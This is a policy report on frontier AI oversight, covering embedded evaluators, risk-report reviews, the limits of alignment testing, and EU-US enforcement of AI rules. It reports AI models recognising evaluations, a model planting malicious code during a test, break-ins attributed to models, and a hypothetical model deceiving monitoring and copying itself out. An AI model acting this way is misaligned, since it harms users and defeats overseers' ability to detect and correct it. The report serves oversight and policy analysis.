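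Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under the new arrangement, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face.

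Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank cannot legally send its supervisors away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raised this objection a month before the arrangement began, and added that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

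### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to his company too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject of its work |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
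| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning text, many transcripts from training and testing, and some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

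OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays to publication. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because, according to OpenAI, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, the board's committee would learn of it, but not the public.

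Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot have a finding removed simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

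Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is evidence of its independence. Still, a company that has discussed buying its assessor should tell anyone who relies on the assessment.

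Several researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But the critics are right that the programme falls short of the promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety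 Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the four-month pilot, and Nightingale researchers said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low. METR has largely accepted that conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report had not established that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. For instance, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

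In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a harder question, whether Anthropic's models might act against human interests. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and had none of the access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

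Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment the company does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026. It based that guess mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or the way Anthropic had trained the models.

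METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's agreement therefore provides little assurance about later models. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the case for safety weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic has released several since July.

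METR had much deeper access for the two documents it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its safety framework, so if crossing such a threshold triggers duties under that framework, California's attorney general could ask whether the company fulfilled them.

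METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Outsiders have to take more of this assessment on trust than of October's lighter review, even though METR had deeper access and knew far more when it wrote it.

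### What a test can show

Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developer intends. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may reveal little about how it will behave in use.

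Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A model without one always passes their test, and a model with one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is:

0.1q ÷ (0.1q + 0.9)

If such a model would pass only one time in five, a pass cuts the chance from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises every test and behaves well, q is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, so the testers learn nothing from the pass. The institute's 96% means that testers cannot assume q is low, though it is not a value for q, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

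A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July, during a hacking test run by the institute, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that real people used. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

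In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no amount of testing can prove that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals one during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that tests can establish that a model is biased or has a dangerous capability. They also compare the access needed to produce the evidence each law calls for with the access independent evaluators can get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They think better access agreements could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but that closing it for SB 53 would take forms of access that independent evaluators do not yet routinely have.

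The paper's logic about hidden aims is sound, but it overstates what the laws require. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires proof that a model has no hidden aims. The argument is stronger against developers' own claims, such as Anthropic's claim that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. The paper is also wrong that SB 53 dropped civil penalties.

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside models as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to rely on alone. Probes also require access to the model's internal workings, which voluntary agreements seldom provide but the Commission can now demand.

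### Evidence beyond the test

Evaluators with access to a company's records can study how a model behaved outside alignment tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Training records might also show, before any test does, that a developer accidentally rewarded cheating.

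Real incidents provide evidence that tests cannot. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside check by METR, Anthropic found a set that its own earlier search had missed, including evidence of a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the break-in to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. This search could also have gaps because it relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct, which is a good reason to let outsiders repeat part of it.

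Evaluators can learn much more from an incident, which proves that something can go wrong, than from a lack of incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming test result by saying the model thought the situation wasn't real.

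Process evidence about a company's own precautions does not depend on whether a model can detect that it is being tested. For example, an auditor can check how the company isolates its test machines. This check would not show whether a model has hidden aims, but it could limit the harm if the model has them.

### Who accredits the auditors

The Accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a company's controls, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if customers or regulators insisted on accreditation. But her description of the Accord is accurate, and her minimum conditions are modest: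 qualified assessors, disclosed conflicts, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. No comparable public system covers the people who test frontier models or judge a developer's risk report. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, on the conditions that evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to report on its work at OpenAI.

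Financial auditors also once largely supervised themselves. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from selling several kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of each company's directors, rather than its managers, must hire the auditor, and the audit firm must replace the partner in charge every five years.

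AI evaluation has few of these protections. OpenAI vets Transluce's staff, and METR depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR's published criticism is evidence that it has stayed independent so far, but financial audit rules exist so that investors do not have to rely on an auditor's character. A similar law for AI could let a public body choose evaluators or approve a list of them, and forbid developers to dismiss an evaluator over an unwelcome finding. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so who qualifies as an auditor will soon have legal consequences there.

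AI audits would still differ from financial audits in another way, because accountants can compare a company's books with detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weak one to auditing whether a company has isolated its tests or followed its own framework. An accreditation body could examine assessors on that work now. To examine them on assessing loss of control, it would first need an agreed method, which Cotra argues researchers cannot develop while companies keep most of the evidence private.

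## Enforcing one side's rules against a company on the other

An authority can act on an outside evaluator's findings only if it has power over the company. Most frontier developers keep their staff, computers and money in the United States, where the European Commission cannot seize anything. The US government has much more direct control over those companies, including over what they may sell to Europeans.

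### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers distinguish the power to make rules for someone (prescriptive jurisdiction), the power to decide a case involving them (adjudicative jurisdiction) and the power to compel them to obey (enforcement jurisdiction).

International law lets a state make rules about conduct abroad if it has a real connection to that conduct, such as sales on its own market. The limits on enforcing those rules abroad are much stricter. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

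The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can rule against that developer, and the EU courts can review the decision. But Commission officials cannot search a data centre in Texas. To make the developer obey, the Commission depends on what the developer has in Europe, such as bank accounts, subsidiaries and customers it wants to keep.

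### A developer that refuses to answer and leaves

Suppose a US company with no EU office sells an advanced model in Europe. The Commission sends it a request for information. The company refuses to answer, blocks European users and dismisses its EU representative.

The Commission could still fine the company after it left the EU market, both for refusing to answer and for any duties it broke while it was selling the model. The company might argue that it no longer had to answer once it had left. A court would probably reject this, because otherwise any developer could end an investigation by withdrawing.

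Collecting the fine would be harder. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is authentic, and the Commission can then use that country's ordinary procedures to seize assets there. A company without an office in the EU may still have assets there, such as money owed by European customers or an EU trade mark. The Commission could not collect from the company's representative, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows it to fine only the developer.

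An American court would almost certainly not help collect the fine. Since *The Antelope* (1825), US courts have followed the rule that they do not enforce another country's penal laws. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. The uniform act on recognising foreign court judgments, which California and many other states have adopted, also excludes fines. A hospital that won damages from the developer in a French court would have a much better chance of collecting.

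The Commission might be able to get evidence through US courts. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets them order a company to produce documents for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute could cover a Commission competition investigation. The Commission had told the Court that it did not want such help, and the trial judge later refused AMD's request for the documents. In an AI case, the Commission could make the request itself, but a judge could still refuse it.

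One example is Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview had no EU office and denied that EU law applied to it, and by October 2025 it had apparently paid nothing. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. The AI Act gives the Commission no power to fine directors.

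The leading AI developers have more to lose in Europe than Clearview, which had no customers there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have Irish subsidiaries. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. Leaving would cost it €4 billion in sales each year, while the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be €600 million, or less than eight weeks of those sales. If only 2% of its turnover came from the EU, the maximum fine would exceed a full year of European sales. The threat to leave is therefore most credible from a company with little business in Europe, and the Commission would also find it hardest to collect a fine from such a company.

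A withdrawal would also hurt European customers, who would have to replace the model and rebuild whatever they had connected to it. The Commission's guidelines could add to the burden for some of them. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and a European company still builds the model into a product it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. A start-up could then have duties it could not meet, such as evaluating a model it can use only through the developer's servers, so most companies in this position would have to switch to a competitor's model.

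### How the EU has collected fines

A company that appeals against a Commission fine must normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. When fining companies with a European business, the EU has had more trouble with delay and defeat in court than with refusal to pay.

| Company and year | Law | Fine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2009 | Competition | €1.06 billion | Intel paid, won its appeal in 2022 and got the money back. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for part of the conduct, which a court cut to €237 million in 2025. |
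| Google (Shopping), 2017 | Competition | €2.42 billion | The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. |
| Google (AdSense), 2019 | Competition | €1.49 billion | The General Court annulled the fine in 2024. |
| Meta, 2023 | Privacy | €1.2 billion | Meta appealed, and the Irish authority cannot collect until a court confirms the fine. |

Luxembourg's data protection authority imposed a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon in 2021, but Ingham (2026) reports in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* that Amazon has since had it overturned.

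Intel's case took 16 years from the original fine to the 2025 judgment. An AI developer that appealed a fine could expect to keep selling newer models for years before it knew what it owed, although it would have to set the money aside.

### American retaliation over EU digital rules

The US government has threatened to answer EU fines with trade measures. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US Trade Representative to investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. According to TechInformed, it can also impose fees or restrictions on a foreign country's services.

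President Trump threatened a Section 301 case in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion under competition law (Fortnam, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*, 2025). On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million. Eleven days later USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" (MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). USTR also named European companies that benefit from access to the US market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI among them, so a dispute over platform law could hurt Europe's best-known AI developer. The same month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the platform rules, from entering the United States.

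On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative (USTR), replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). The next day Trump promised to "immediately initiate" an investigation (Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*) and demanded that the EU reverse its fines. But USTR generally has to publish a notice, take comments and hold any hearings before it can impose a tariff, and it had not formally opened the investigation by 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026).

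In November the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners (Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026)). The rate for EU goods would be 15%, but the stated reason was manufacturing practices (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China* (2026)). This rate matches the cap on most US tariffs that the two sides agreed to in 2025 (TTNews' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*).

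The Commission may open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, an awkward time because the comment period on the tariffs runs until 5 January 2027. The European Parliament also attached a condition to the 2025 trade deal that provides for suspension if the United States has not implemented its terms by the end of 2026, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

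In public the Commission has not given way. A spokesperson said its technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", TechInformed reported. Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reports that trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič promised to "protect our tech sovereignty" even though US officials had tied lower steel and aluminium tariffs to easing the rules. The Commission also fined Google again ten months after Trump's first threat, which is better evidence than its public statements. The €890 million fine was far below the DMA's maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover, but the Commission rarely fines companies near the maximum, so the amount does not show that the threats worked.

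They may still affect which cases the Commission opens, though nobody outside the Commission can count the investigations it decided not to start. Uuk cites a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of stricter AI regulation if other countries did not follow.

An AI Act fine would probably provoke a similar complaint, because most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American. The charge of discrimination would be weak, since European companies with models above the compute threshold have the same duties. But Section 301 also covers practices that are merely "unreasonable", and USTR itself decides which ones are. If a qualified majority of member states agreed that the US was using economic coercion, the EU could retaliate with tariffs and restrictions on services under its 2023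 Anti-Coercion Instrument.

### US control over the models Europeans use

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, including in Europe. The European Commission could do nothing about it, because the AI Act lets it remove a model from the European market but not order a company to supply one. A 1996 EU regulation, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Extending it to AI export controls would not make an American developer disobey the US government.

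Export controls could also obstruct the Commission's inspections. If the Commission demanded a model's weights for testing, the US government might require the developer to get a licence before handing them over. Testing at the developer's offices in California might not solve the problem, because showing the weights to foreign inspectors could count as an export. If the two demands conflicted, the developer would probably obey the US government, which could imprison its executives. It could then tell the Commission that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent, and Article 101 requires one or the other for a fine. The US and the EU could avoid this conflict by agreeing in advance on licences for official testers.

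US authorities may object when a company complies with European law. In August 2025 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign rules could break US consumer law. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does neither, but obeying a European demand that a model refuse certain political content could count as censoring Americans if the developer applied the restriction worldwide.

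### One incident, several reports

More often, European and American rules overlap without contradicting each other. Nannini and colleagues list several EU laws that can apply at once to the provider of an AI agent, including the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors.

Suppose a large, publicly traded developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that its model has deceived the company's monitoring software and copied itself and a database of European customers to an outside server. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and provides cloud services in Europe.

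| Rule | Recipient | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity authority | 9 a.m. on 2 February, with more detail by 9 a.m. on 4 February |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 9 a.m. on 4 February |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 4 February |
| US securities rules | The public, through the SEC | 5 February, if the company decides on 1 February that investors would consider the incident important |
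| Code of Practice | AI Office | 6 February |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 16 February |

The two state laws would apply only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The GDPR requires no report if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The developer must therefore make several legal judgments in the first three days, when it knows least about what happened. The safest approach is to meet the shortest deadline and send every authority the same facts, marked as provisional. But a mistaken guess in one report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit in another country, so lawyers have a reason to keep the first reports brief.

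Confidentiality rules limit what US and EU authorities can share with each other. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Stricter limits apply to classified test results.

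The company can remove some of these barriers. In merger cases, companies often sign waivers that let American and European authorities discuss their confidential documents, because the companies want both decisions quickly. A developer under investigation has less reason to let investigators share its information, but governments could make a waiver a condition of any settlement.

### Reducing the duplication

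Faveri and colleagues use "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap and consistency between different authorities' rules. They argue that it helps trade and stops companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

Under a 1998 mutual recognition agreement, the United States and the EU accept certain test results and inspections from each other. Each side keeps its own rules, but an approved laboratory in Germany can check that a radio meets American requirements before the manufacturer exports it. The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment but failed for electrical safety, where the two sides could not agree on how the US workplace safety agency should approve European laboratories. Its provisions on medicines had little effect until the authorities revised them in 2017. US and EU inspectors then spent about two years assessing one another before the US recognised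 every member state's inspections of factories making human medicines.

AI testing is less ready for mutual recognition. Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems under an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover general-purpose models. The United States also has no compulsory federal test that a European result could satisfy. The EU's AI Office could still use a test by CAISI, the US testing centre, as evidence without a treaty. It would need to know which version of the model CAISI had tested and with what safeguards, since a result for the public version may not apply to a version used inside the company.

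Incident reports would be easier to combine. SB 53 already lets California accept a report under an equivalent federal system, but a report to the AI Office does not qualify. California's legislature could extend the rule to foreign systems that are at least as strict and that give the state the same information. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a similar change within the EU, a single entry point for reports under several laws, including the GDPR and NIS2.

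A developer can also write one safety framework for both the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws, since they cover much of the same content, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the protection of model weights. But if a large developer published a single document containing everything it promised the AI Office, California's attorney general could use SB 53 to enforce promises that the Commission cannot enforce directly. A cautious lawyer would advise keeping two documents, one of them mostly confidential. California could remove this incentive to publish less by setting minimum requirements for the framework, so that a company could not reduce its duties by leaving things out.

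### Do EU rules become global by default?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies may follow a strict EU rule everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more, and other governments may then copy the rule.

The argument about companies works well for duties that concern the model itself. A developer trains a model once and stores its weights under one security system. If the developer improves that security or removes a dangerous capability to satisfy the AI Office, users in Brazil benefit too. But they do not get the same information, because the developer sends its full Model Report only to the AI Office.

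A company can easily withhold an AI model from Europe, release it there months late, or switch off one feature there. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest where a company can easily separate its European service.

Other governments have copied EU digital laws before. *Latest EU Google Fine Confirms DMA Was Built to Target American Success*, published by the US technology policy group ITIF, cites British and Japanese laws on digital markets as examples. ITIF opposes such rules and wants Washington to see them as a spreading threat, but these laws do resemble the EU's. The EU's frontier AI rules have spread less. None of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has copied the EU's evaluation duty, and New York and Illinois followed California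 instead. According to Uuk, the New York Times found that the AI Act, once praised as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale.

American pressure also discourages other countries from copying EU rules. USTR's December 2025 warning extended to countries that adopt an "EU-style strategy". According to *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), Greer has told US legislators that South Korea promised not to use its digital laws in a discriminatory way, and that Section 301 is available if it breaks that promise. A country that depends on exports to the United States may decide to rely on the safety work that developers already do for Europe instead of passing its own law.

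## Proposals for international enforcement

Researchers and officials have proposed several systems for enforcing AI safety standards between countries, most of them copied from other fields. As of 6 December 2026, none of these systems exists.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified regulators, as in civil aviation | A new international organisation | It audits states; national regulators inspect companies | Other states refuse the country's AI products and may refuse to sell it chips |
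| Peer review, as in the fight against money laundering | A group of governments | Experts from other member states | The group lists the country publicly, and businesses become wary of it |
| Inspected facilities, as in nuclear safeguards | A treaty, plus an agreement with each state | International inspectors | Their agency refers the state to the UN Security Council |
| Mutual restraint, as in US–Russian arms control | The two governments | Each side checks the other | The other side stops holding back |
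| International monopoly | One international body | The same body, which looks for rival projects | Member states act against the rival |

### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and audit each country's regulator, which would enforce them on developers. A country that let violations go unpunished could lose its certification. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

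Governments usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each is tempted to leave the job to the others. Trager and colleagues would therefore require every member to write the trade bans into law as a condition of certification. The bans would then apply to a rule-breaker by default, and governments would have to act together to stop them.

Civil aviation works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national authorities. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

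Safety standards are easier to enforce in aviation than in AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can detain it. Crashes are public, and every airline loses passengers after one. An AI model's answers cross borders over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits, which trace sustainable timber from the forest to the shop, but a car would be harder to trace because it contains the work of thousands of suppliers.

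Mexico also needed American passengers more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. In AI, European countries would be the more dependent side. If they banned American models because the United States had no federal regulator, they would lose access to most of the best models. Certification could discipline a small country that wanted to attract careless developers, but it would work against the United States only if most other large markets joined in.

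Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments tend to sign trade treaties they already want to keep.

### Peer review and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members send experts to review one another's laws and check whether the authorities apply them. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

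The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was not established by treaty and cannot fine anyone. Much of the pressure on the countries it lists comes from banks, which check payments to those countries more closely or refuse to handle them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

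One advantage of peer review for AI is that reviewers would judge a country's regulator rather than its models, so they would not need an agreed measure of dangerous capabilities. The 24-country assessment by Qiao and colleagues already compares national arrangements. But AI has no real equivalent of the banks. Cloud companies come closest, since most developers rent computers from a few of them, though the largest also build frontier models or invest in companies that do.

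Powerful countries can also ignore a bad review more easily. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, which were nearly all of the companies the law covered.

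### Inspecting facilities

*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the nuclear institutions of the 20th century as a template, because they let peaceful nuclear energy spread while controlling the materials for bombs. Advanced chips are the nearest AI equivalent of those materials.

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the treaty leaves the details to an agreement between the agency and each state. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so both sides know how precise the accounts must be. If a country hides material or turns inspectors away, the agency's board can refer it to the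 Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The nuclear inspection system depends on material that inspectors can weigh and that only a limited number of plants can produce. It also serves a common interest, because few countries want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. It still failed to detect Iran's secret programme before an opposition group exposed it in 2002. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the sanctions that followed, the 2015 deal, and the American withdrawal that undermined the deal.

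AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparing it to nuclear technology raises hopes of stopping models from spreading too high. The objection about spread is right for finished models, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. The comparison holds up better for training new models, which still takes large numbers of chips.

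A bigger obstacle is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. Each of the five also has a veto in the Security Council. An AI treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt the two countries where nearly all frontier developers are based.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold and let the network of AI safety institutes pause a project. This would greatly expand the institutes' authority, since most of them now test models by invitation.

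### Restraint between the United States and China

A two-country agreement would need no new organisation. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

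The first claim depends heavily on the second. Let G be what a country gains if it breaks the agreement undetected, L what it loses if the other side finds out in time and abandons restraint, and p the chance of being found out. Keeping the agreement pays if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If a secret lead in AI is worth three times as much as the agreement, each side needs a more than 75% chance of catching the other to deter cheating. A government that fears losing control of its own models gains less from cheating, so weaker verification is enough to deter it.

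Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that the United States would keep an agreement because its courts enforce the law, while China would cheat and gain an advantage (NIPP, 2026). They compare this to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. An even better example for their argument is the huge secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran after joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. But that treaty had no inspections, so the example is a reason to insist on verification and does not show that verification would fail.

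Verification can also stop for political reasons. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and American inspectors did not return.

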